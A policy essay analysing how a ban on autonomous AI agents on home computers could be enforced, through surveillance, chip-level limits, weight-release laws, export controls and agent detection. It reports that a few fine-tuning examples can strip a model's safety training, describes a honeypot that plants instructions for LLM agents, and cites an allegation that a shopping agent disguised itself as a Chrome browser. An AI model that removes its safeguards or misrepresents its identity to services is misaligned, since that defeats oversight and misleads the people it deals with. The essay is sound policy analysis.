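In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the most extreme threat, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and calls such a technology a black ball. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be a black ball. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would have used one despite the threat of punishment.

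In such a world, governments would have to prevent nearly every attempt. Bostrom doubts that slowing research or changing people's motives would be enough, and he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene when they saw something suspicious. He argues that such surveillance might be necessary for survival if the danger were real, but he does not claim that a black ball exists or that anyone should build this system now.

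Suppose a future model that fits on a home computer could help one person kill millions. In the earlier illustration, about 5 million American computers could run a strong agent. If one owner in a million wanted to cause such a disaster, there would be five of them, and perhaps fifty worldwide. If monitoring caught each with the same independent probability, the chance that at least one got through would be:

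| Chance of catching each person | At least one of 5 gets through | At least one of 50 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

This is why Bostrom's argument requires extremely effective policing, and why partial enforcement, which might be adequate for email agents, would fail here. The table also weakens the use of his argument to justify software on home computers. The few people the software most needed to catch would have the strongest reasons to remove it, use an unmonitored version of Linux or keep a computer offline. To catch 99.9% of them, a government would probably have to control hardware and watch people directly, as in Bostrom's imagined system.

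Such power could cause a catastrophe of its own. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance could help a dictatorship last much longer by finding opponents before they organised. A world government could be worse, since no free country would remain outside it. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny, but it is hard to weigh against the threat that surveillance is meant to prevent, because nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk. A surveillance system might also outlast the threat that justified it.

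Even a well-meaning government could lose control of the system. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen in on more than 100 people, including the prime minister. Monitoring software on home computers could also discourage lawful political activity, such as the activist media and political organising that Sokhansanj says people can do more safely with local AI.

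Defenders of surveillance can reply that courts, independent inspectors and public audits would reduce these risks, and that safeguards for liberty are little use after a catastrophe. This is reasonable if the threat is specific and nothing else can stop it. But the attacks that open-weight agents have carried out so far fall far short of those conditions, since ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of those that Britain's cyber security agency had seen.

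Bostrom's argument would also give governments reason to restrict a sufficiently dangerous model itself, whether or not anyone ran it as an agent. A chatbot that helped a terrorist build a weapon could be catastrophic even if the terrorist approved every step. An autonomy ban would not cover that chatbot, though it would cover an agent that answers email without approval, which threatens nobody's survival.

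## Limits built into consumer chips

A limit built into a chip would be harder to remove than monitoring software, which a computer's owner can delete. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, separate from the 20 inference controls, and rated how ready each one was in April 2026. Three of the designs could in principle work on a chip in someone's home: a meter, a licence that expires and a second processor that guards the first. Engineers proposed them mainly for data-centre chips and mostly to control training.

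### Counting the arithmetic

A meter counts the operations a chip performs and stops the chip at a limit. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which the manufacturer spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip stops working properly. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

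A cheaper option is to adapt counters that chips already have. The H100 counts its operations and memory reads, and engineers could set a maximum for those counts. Ansari considers this the design most vulnerable to cheating, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can change them.

A meter suits a cap on training much better than a ban on agents, because an agent needs only about 10¹⁶ FLOP to write the example task's output. An RTX 5090 can perform about 100 trillion ordinary graphics operations per second, so a game that used a third of that would pass 10¹⁶ in five minutes, and a film render would pass it sooner. Six long chatbot answers would take about as many operations as the agent. Any limit low enough to stop the agent would therefore make the card useless for its lawful purposes.

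A meter that recorded the type of operation would be better at identifying AI. Neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add up the results, and Ansari cites an analysis from RAND, an American think tank, that treats a high share of such operations as a sign of AI. The meter would usually distinguish a language model from a film render, although many games and rendering programs now use small neural networks to clean up their images. It would not distinguish an agent from a chatbot that uses the same weights.

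### Licences that expire

A licensed chip needs regular permission to keep working. It generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority checks its records and returns a licence containing the number, a new allowance and a digital signature that only the authority can produce. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer permanently built into it. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. If no valid licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

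The licence does not measure the work a chip does. The authority learns which chip the renewal request came from, and perhaps who owns the chip and where it is. If the authority refuses to renew the licence, the owner's games, film renders, chatbot and agent all stop together.

A limit might not even stop games and home agents equally. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its computing performance. That would ruin a training run and cut a game from 60 frames per second to less than one. But a home agent spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so it would slow down much less. An RTX 5090 can perform about 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 1% of that is enough to write 37 tokens per second with the 27-billion-weight model, compared with 60 before. The example task, including 100,000 tokens of reading, would take about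 two and a quarter hours instead of just under one. A limit meant for training would therefore have to be changed for a gaming card, for example by slowing the memory too.

### A processor that guards the chip

The most ambitious design, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), seals a second processor into an enclosure with the AI chip. Every instruction and all data going in or out pass through this guard processor, which checks them against a set of rules. On a home graphics card, it could work like this:

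1. A program tries to load a model, and the guard computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes.
2. The guard compares the fingerprint with a list and allows or blocks the model.
3. While the model runs, the guard counts operations and checks any other rules.
4. It produces a signed record, which the owner or an inspector can show to someone else.

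If someone opens the enclosure, sensors erase the guard's secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

A guard with this much access could distinguish a game or a film render from a language model. Recognising a particular model would be harder, because people quantize and retrain models, and each change produces a new fingerprint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A list of forbidden models would miss a copy with one altered number. A list of permitted models would block that copy, but also a hospital's own version of a lawful model.

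To tell an agent from a chatbot, the guard would have to turn the tokens back into text and look for tool calls. Even then it could not detect the most important fact, whether the user approved the action, because the click on "approve" goes to a program on the computer's main processor and never reaches the graphics card.

| Design | What it measures | Can it tell a language model from a game or film render? | Can it tell an agent from a chatbot? |
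|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Number of operations, perhaps their type | Usually, if it records the type | No |
| Expiring licence | Whether the chip has permission | No | No |
| Guard processor | Instructions and data entering and leaving the chip | Probably | Only by reading the text, and it can't see approvals |

### Checking the whole computer

Attestation could extend the check beyond the graphics card, using a security chip that Windows 11 officially requires. As the computer starts, each piece of software fingerprints the next one and stores the result in the chip. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and a distant server can compare it with the software it expects. Some online games already refuse to run on Windows 11 computers without such a chip, to make cheating harder.

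To enforce an autonomy ban, the licensing authority could own the distant server. The server would renew a graphics card's licence only if the computer ran an approved operating system, and that system would let only approved programs use a language model. An approved agent would ask the user before each action. Nobody would have to read the user's email to check that the agent had asked, because the operating system would block any agent that didn't.

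These limits would burden everyone who writes software. The agent loop is a short piece of ordinary code, so the operating system would have to stop people from running their own programs, or at least keep those programs away from any model. An iPhone already restricts software in roughly this way, but a programmer's laptop or a laboratory's Linux computer could not serve its purpose under such a rule. The operating system would also have to prevent a small program from clicking "approve" on the user's behalf.

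Attestation also has a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have published a series of attacks on Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area inside a processor, and Ansari treats its history as a warning. NVIDIA's attestation on the H100 does not yet work across several chips, which is a serious problem for training but not for a home agent, which often needs only one chip. However, NVIDIA built the feature for data centres, and its gaming cards don't offer it.

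### How close the designs are

None of the three designs is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Attestation that builds on existing commercial chips could be ready sooner, but a version that resists serious attack also needs research. Cloud billing records, export controls and inspections are among the methods that already work, but they do little about a computer at home. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. The ratings come from published work, so they could miss a chip company's secret prototype.

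Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and that the hardware would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. By that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A chip in a home would also have to resist tampering by its owner. The H100's protections stop one cloud customer from accessing another's data, but according to RAND they do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. Ansari expects commercial users to look mostly for software flaws and better-resourced groups to try physical methods, such as disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks a licence.

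Physical attacks are less worrying for a mass-market rule, since most people won't solder wires to an expensive card. A flaw that software can exploit is more dangerous, because one person can find it and everyone else can download the exploit. In 2018, hackers published such a flaw in the NVIDIA chip inside Nintendo's Switch games console. The faulty code was in permanent memory, so no update could repair the roughly 15 million consoles already sold.

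### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict one kind of work on gaming cards. In early 2021 the cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted more of them to reach gamers and wanted to sell miners a separate line of products. That February it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half.

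Mining Ethereum meant repeating one calculation continuously, with many small reads from scattered places in memory, which games rarely do for long. NVIDIA's software checked for features of this calculation, though the company did not publish which ones. A check involving the driver, the card's firmware and the chip was supposed to stop owners from removing the limit.

Within three weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some computers. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May the company extended the limiter to new versions of several faster cards, but the cards it had already sold remained unrestricted. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum ended mining four months later, so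 the limiter no longer served a purpose.

NVIDIA's mining limiter lasted about 15 months before a nearly complete bypass appeared, and it reduced miners' earnings in the meantime. Its effect on the supply of cards is unclear, because card prices also rose and fell with the price of cryptocurrency. NVIDIA was protecting its sales, while a government could require stronger hardware or penalise people who distribute a bypass. But NVIDIA's detection problem was much easier. The limiter had to recognise one repetitive calculation that few lawful programs resembled, whereas a forbidden agent and a lawful chatbot can perform exactly the same calculation.

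### Whether gaming cards would count as AI chips

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. It reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000 can't contain an H100, because the chip alone costs that much. This is true, but the H100's price is a poor guide to which machines can run an agent. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a desktop card that sold for roughly $8,500 in 2025, has 96 GB of memory, more than the H100's 80 GB. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB and reads from its memory about half as fast as an H100 does.

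A definition based on performance would therefore probably include the strongest gaming cards, while one based on how companies market their chips could leave them out. For example, the performance threshold in the American export rules of October 2023 covered the RTX 4090, and NVIDIA made a slightly slower version for China. Classifying a card as an AI chip would not by itself put it under control. The cluster rule in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave a single card at home unregistered.

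Plan A would leave consumer chips alone unless production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels. Governments might then tax the chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI. A chip that could not train a model might still run one, so even this redesign would do little to help enforce a ban on autonomous AI. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for existing ones.

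### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law in the United States, concerns where chips are and is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on the website of Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three such bills, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress passes the defence bill every year, so the Act has a good chance, but it was not yet law on 5 December.

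The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require some way to check whether an exported chip had been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would be enough and that the first requirements could take a year to start. More advanced mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

One of the options is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message:

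greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years. These checks could show that a chip was not in China, but not whether it was running an agent.

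Whether the Act covers gaming cards depends on its final definitions. The May 2025 text from Representative Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers chips and computers in certain export categories. Those categories are based largely on performance, so top gaming cards shipped abroad could fall within them. A later House draft would let the Commerce Department narrow the list to chips marketed for AI data centres. Both versions apply to exports and transfers in foreign countries, so a card sold to an American household would not need a tracker.

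The bill also does not require remote control of chips. *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress is close to requiring location checks on some chips while expressly declining to require the kind of limit that an autonomy ban would need.

### Running a model without a graphics card

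If a government restricted graphics cards, people could run some models on a computer's main processor. A typical recent desktop reads its ordinary memory at about 90 GB per second. At that speed, it could produce at most 6 tokens per second with the 27-billion-weight model, so the example task would take more than nine hours.

A mixture-of-experts model would be much faster. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fits in a computer with 32 GB of memory, where it could generate at most about 53 tokens per second. At half that speed, it could write the task's 200,000 tokens in about two hours.

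The limit would therefore have to cover main processors too, including the ones in Macs and phones. These chips run everything else on the device, and language models use the same basic multiplications as spreadsheets and photo editors. A limit that halted the processor would turn off the whole computer. A narrower one would have to detect AI by its pattern of calculations, which a programmer could rearrange, though the model would then run more slowly.

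### How long old devices would last

A rule for new chips would not affect the devices people already own. Suppose a fixed share *r* of these devices goes out of use each year. Then:

share still in use after *t* years = (1 − *r*)ᵗ

| Share going out of use each year | Still in use after 4 years | Still in use after 10 years | Years until only 10% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 22 |
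| 20% | 41% | 11% | 10 |
| 30% | 24% | 3% | 6.5 |

At a loss rate of 20% a year, about 540,000 of the 5 million powerful American machines in the earlier illustration would still work after ten years, more than ten times the 50,000 people assumed to be running unapproved agents. The decline would also start late, because shops would keep selling unrestricted chips while engineers developed the new ones. If development began in January 2027 and took between 18 months and 4 years, the share of unrestricted machines would fall to 10% between late 2038 and spring 2041.

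The people an enforcer most wanted to reach would probably keep their machines longest. Someone who upgrades a gaming computer usually sells the old graphics card, so it stays in use. Unrestricted cards would also become more valuable once new ones had limits.

A government could order NVIDIA to add a limit to existing cards through a driver or firmware update. Gamers might accept the update because new games often need new drivers. An agent that already works doesn't need one, so its owner could keep the old driver and never connect that computer to NVIDIA's servers. A buy-back scheme would reach more people, but at $2,000 per machine, it would cost $10 billion for the 5 million powerful machines alone. It would also remove only the machines whose owners agreed to sell.

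Gomes proposes chip-level attestation as an alternative to restricting open-weight models, so that people could download them freely while the hardware checked how they were used. He acknowledges that old hardware would make the transition difficult. This is a severe problem for an autonomy ban, because the same downloaded file would run on chips with or without the safeguard.

### Whether a limit in the chip is surveillance

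A meter that stopped at a fixed limit and reported nothing would restrict people without monitoring them. An expiring licence would reveal somewhat more, because the authority would know that a registered owner's card was still in use. Such a licence would resemble car registration, except that a mistake by the authority could disable millions of computers at once.

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to those for medicines such as Xanax. Under those rules, factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people notice nothing. The comparison is fair for a few chip factories and data centres, but an autonomy ban would have to control what each buyer does with a chip at home, which would require much closer supervision.

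A guard processor that read prompts and tool calls would be endpoint surveillance, even though it sat inside a chip. It would be more intrusive than monitoring software in one respect, because the owner could not remove it without risking the card. The chip could instead report only whether the owner had obeyed the rule, which could work well for a training limit, where it only has to compare two numbers. To judge approval, however, the chip would need access to the user's messages and clicks, just as monitoring software would. Ansari concludes more generally that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

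A locked-down computer runs only approved programs, so a ban could work without surveillance, at least on new devices. A government would have to decide whether taking away people's freedom to run their own software was any better than monitoring how they used it.

Licences could also have a narrower use. A court could suspend the licence of someone convicted of a serious crime committed with an agent, much as it can suspend a dangerous driver's. This would not require monitoring anyone else's work. However, every owner would need a licence, and the offender could still buy an old card.

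## Restricting model files and the services agents use

An enforcer could restrict the model files that reach a device and the requests that an agent sends from it, without controlling the device itself. Governments could limit who publishes and hosts model weights, and the email providers, banks and shops that an agent deals with could check who or what is sending each request. Controls on the device have drawbacks, since limits built into new chips would take years to reach most homes, and software that judged whether a user had approved an action would have to read that user's messages.

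### Why nobody can recall a release

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted them online as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central site. Meta asked websites to remove their copies but could do nothing about the ones on private disks. Developers now often publish weights on purpose, so copies spread even faster. The 27-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 15 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick.

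Old copies do lose value compared with newer models. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 5.7 months. If that continues, the leading models two years from now will complete tasks about 18 times as long as today's can. A hacker with an old model would then be searching for flaws that defenders had already found with newer ones. The gap would matter much less to someone whose agent answers email, because email will be about as hard to answer in 2028 as it is now. An autonomy ban would prohibit that agent however far it fell behind newer models. Its owner could also improve it by training the old weights on a newer model's answers or by switching to a better agent program.

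A government could still make weights harder to get by ordering sites such as Hugging Face to remove listed models or check who downloads them. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to share contact details before downloading a model. Such orders would probably stop many casual users, who take whatever is easiest to find, but not someone willing to use a torrent or a foreign site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A site that searched only for exact matches would also miss altered copies of listed models, just as a guard processor in a chip would.

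In the United States, the argument about hosting has mostly concerned Chinese models. According to a September 2026 article in Lawfare, there has been talk of making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

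Making hosting companies liable could do more to control agents that run on their servers than agents that run on personal devices. The open-weight agent that broke into Firefox ran on hosting companies' servers, and anyone without a powerful computer also depends on such companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to models. An autonomy ban that took this approach would not cover people who run downloaded models at home.

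### Laws on releasing weights

Some rules are lighter for open weights than for closed models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that the EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain documentation duties, though they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models reportedly don't apply to open weights. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

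Three proposals in Congress could change the American position. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system that requires approval before release. If "release" includes publishing weights, as its ordinary meaning suggests, the regulator could stop an open-weight model in advance. Blocking a model after its weights are published would achieve little. Much would also depend on which models count as advanced, since many that run well on a gaming card are far from the frontier.

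California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that this requirement provoked a debate about its effect on open-source development. A developer can shut down its own servers but not a copy of the model on someone else's laptop. Legislators eventually limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

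Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. In a 2000 ruling on the publication of encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A court might not extend that ruling to weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights.

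None of these laws would stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's progress and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

The supply of new weights therefore depends heavily on Beijing. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it closed China's models, the supply of strong new weights would shrink greatly, whatever Congress did.

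### Where export controls can still work

American export controls have so far not restricted published model weights. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but excluded any that were already public, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. Even without that exclusion, the rule would not have covered models such as Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about a seventeenth of that many operations. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

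In June 2026, the department tried to control closed models instead. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the department relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Nearly three weeks later, the department lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as evidence that such a control is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. The episode also shows that a government can quickly make a hosted model unavailable worldwide, which it cannot do with published weights.

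Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the period before publication, when a single company still holds the weights, and another is computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, but it would have no effect on gaming cards that already run existing ones.

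Export controls also do little to restrict users in the country that imposes them. An article in Just Security makes this point about open models, and adds that controls would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access. An autonomy ban would mainly concern domestic users, so even a perfect export control would do little to help enforce it.

### Removing abilities before release

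Developers could also publish models that lack dangerous abilities. Ordinary safety training leaves those abilities in place. It teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. He also cites a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

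Qi and colleagues' attack worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as on Llama 2, because OpenAI let customers pay for further training. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. That is true, but OpenAI can inspect a customer's training examples and close the account, while no company has that control over a model run at home.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier to remove documents relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text, and these did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, lasting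 more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

Even the largest of these attacks took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula. A gaming card with enough memory could do that in a day and a half if it sustained 100 trillion FLOP per second. An attacker would also have to find the texts that the developer had filtered out, which might be the harder part. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an agent with web access might look up part of what the developer had left out.

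*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a chosen set of weights during training and then erases those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older method, which removes knowledge once training is finished. The models were very small, so the result may not carry over to models people would want to use as agents. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recommends combining technical safeguards with new standards and preparation by society, which seems sensible because these defences are only partial.

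Developers can also test what a hostile user could do with a model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than the company's closed model o3. If the copy had proved more dangerous, OpenAI could have kept the weights private. A government could require developers within its reach to run such tests.

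Autonomy would be much harder to remove than knowledge of biological weapons. A filter can recognise a paper on making a virus more infectious, but no comparable set of documents teaches a model to be an agent. The ability comes from skills that lawful users want, such as following instructions, writing code and planning work. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) showed that a general language model could carry out tasks in a simulated house and a mock online shop with only one or two worked examples in its prompt. The model outperformed systems trained specifically for those tasks.

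A developer could still leave out the extra training that makes recent models reliable over many steps. This would make home agents worse, but other people could supply some of that training. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on 1,866 examples of agents at work, mixed with ordinary conversations. The largest model then did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on kinds of agent task it had not been trained on. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tested a model whose developer had tried to prevent agent use. But they suggest that a model good enough to help with complicated work would also be good enough to run in an agent loop.

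### Whether restriction moves the risk out of sight

Gomes objects to restricting open weights mainly because he expects people would turn to less visible sources, including informal copies, foreign cloud services and smuggled chips. He thinks a government could observe more activity by offering subsidised access to a monitored cloud service.

Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, compared with more than 20 million leading AI chips in the world. Other smugglers surely escaped notice, so this is a minimum. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people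 get around such rules, but their activity was hidden only from employers, because the companies running the tools could see the requests.

His argument about poorer countries is more persuasive. He cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. Elsewhere, downloading a small model may be one of the few ways to use AI without sending data abroad. Restrictions on open weights would therefore burden many people who had nothing to do with the harm.

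Supporters of restriction can reply that slowing the spread of strong models is useful even if some people evade the rules. If a licensing system delayed new open models by six months and Lyptus's trend held, the longest cyber tasks home agents could handle at any given date would be about half as long as without the delay. Defenders could use the delay to find flaws, as those with early access to Mythos Preview did. The benefit would be much smaller if the delay applied only to American models, since users could download Chinese ones.

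If an autonomy ban required cloud companies to enforce approval rules, some of their customers would move to local models to avoid those rules. Their requests would then be processed on a computer that nobody else can see, instead of by a provider that keeps logs. This would be a good reason to make lawful cloud agents convenient, for example by letting users approve a whole plan at once.

Sokhansanj would rather work with the people who develop and use local AI. He proposes oversight shared among open-source contributors, a role for communities in making rules, and safe harbours, which protect people from liability if they follow agreed practices. Under an autonomy ban, a safe harbour could protect the maker of an agent program that asks for approval by default. Many users would probably keep that default, so more home agents would have a person in charge of them without anyone monitoring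 a device, although a criminal would delete the approval step.

### Agents that identify themselves

An agent on a laptop is invisible to an enforcer while it works, but it has to contact someone else's computer to send an email or buy a train ticket. Websites have long asked automated visitors to give their names, and a visitor can easily lie. A newer method lets an honest agent prove its identity:

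1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them on its own website.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request, including the address of the site it is visiting and the time.
3. The receiving site fetches the published key and checks the signature.

An agent can sign each request with a secret key and a time limit, as ChatGPT's agent already does. No one can forge the signature without the key, and the time limit stops anyone from reusing an old request for long. A bank could therefore admit agents from companies that follow the approval rules and refuse the others.

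Signatures identify only agents whose operators want to be recognised. The owner of a home-made agent can leave the signature out, and its requests will look like those from an ordinary browser. To enforce a ban, sites would have to either recognise unsigned agents or require every visitor to prove that a person is present.

### Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

The familiar tool is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. In a 2023 study with 1,400 participants, Searles and colleagues found that people read distorted text correctly 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the setting. The best published bots were correct more than 99% of the time. Newer puzzles distinguish people from computers better. On *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 collection of interactive puzzles, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and the best AI agent 40%. The gap is probably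 smaller now, because the models behind agents have improved a great deal since.

Sites can also study how a visitor moves the mouse. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, Acien and colleagues distinguished human movements from realistic computer-generated ones with 93% accuracy, using a single movement. If a detector was that accurate for both humans and agents, and 1% of a site's visitors were agents, only about one in eight of the visitors it flagged would be an agent. A site could use such a detector to decide who gets an extra puzzle, but it would flag too many humans to justify reporting people to the police. It would not detect the inbox agent, which never moves a mouse.

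Another way to detect agents is to plant instructions that a language model might follow but an older hacking program would ignore. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov of the research organisation Palisade did this on deliberately vulnerable servers. They also measured response times, because a model usually replies faster than a person can type. Among more than 8 million attempted attacks, they found eight probable agents. The experiment ended well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how common agents are now. The test's accuracy is also unknown, because nobody knows how many agents it missed. Developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions planted by strangers, which will make this test less useful if they succeed.

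Companies are already in legal disputes over agents that use a customer's own account. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, alleging that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser when it entered customers' accounts. The AI AGENT Act would instead make large platforms admit agents that a user has authorised. An autonomy ban would require such platforms to refuse some of those agents, so lawmakers would have to reconcile the two requirements.

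A local agent in its owner's browser is the hardest kind for a service to recognise. It uses the right password and connects from the usual home IP address, and the owner may use the same account by hand an hour later. Closing the account would also block the owner's lawful use.

### Proving that a person is present

If sites can't recognise agents reliably, they could ask everyone to prove they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might work. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then stores one on the applicant's phone. When the person opens an account, the phone proves it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. It also gives each site a different pseudonym, so a site can limit each person to one account but can't match that account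 to the person's accounts elsewhere.

Requiring such credentials would help against someone who runs hundreds of agents. A fraudster who needed 300 accounts would need 300 credentials, and buying or stealing them would cost money and leave evidence. The requirement would do much less to stop a single inbox agent, because a credential shows only that the account belongs to a person. The owner can log in, prove that they are human and then let the agent take over. Adler and colleagues even suggest that people could use credentials to show that an AI assistant is acting for them.

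The system would also reduce people's anonymity somewhat, even if the cryptography worked perfectly. The issuer would know who had a credential, and someone without one might lose access to much of the internet. People might be unable to keep two unconnected accounts on the same site, for example to ask for medical advice under a different name. A poorly designed system could let sites and issuers combine their records and identify everyone. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, a company that gives people credentials after scanning their irises, to stop collecting such data for up to three months.

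### Asking the person to confirm the action

A service can ask for approval of an action instead of trying to establish who is using the account. Since 2019, EU rules have generally required two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, such as the customer's phone and a fingerprint. The approval must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment. Some payments are exempt, including many under €30.

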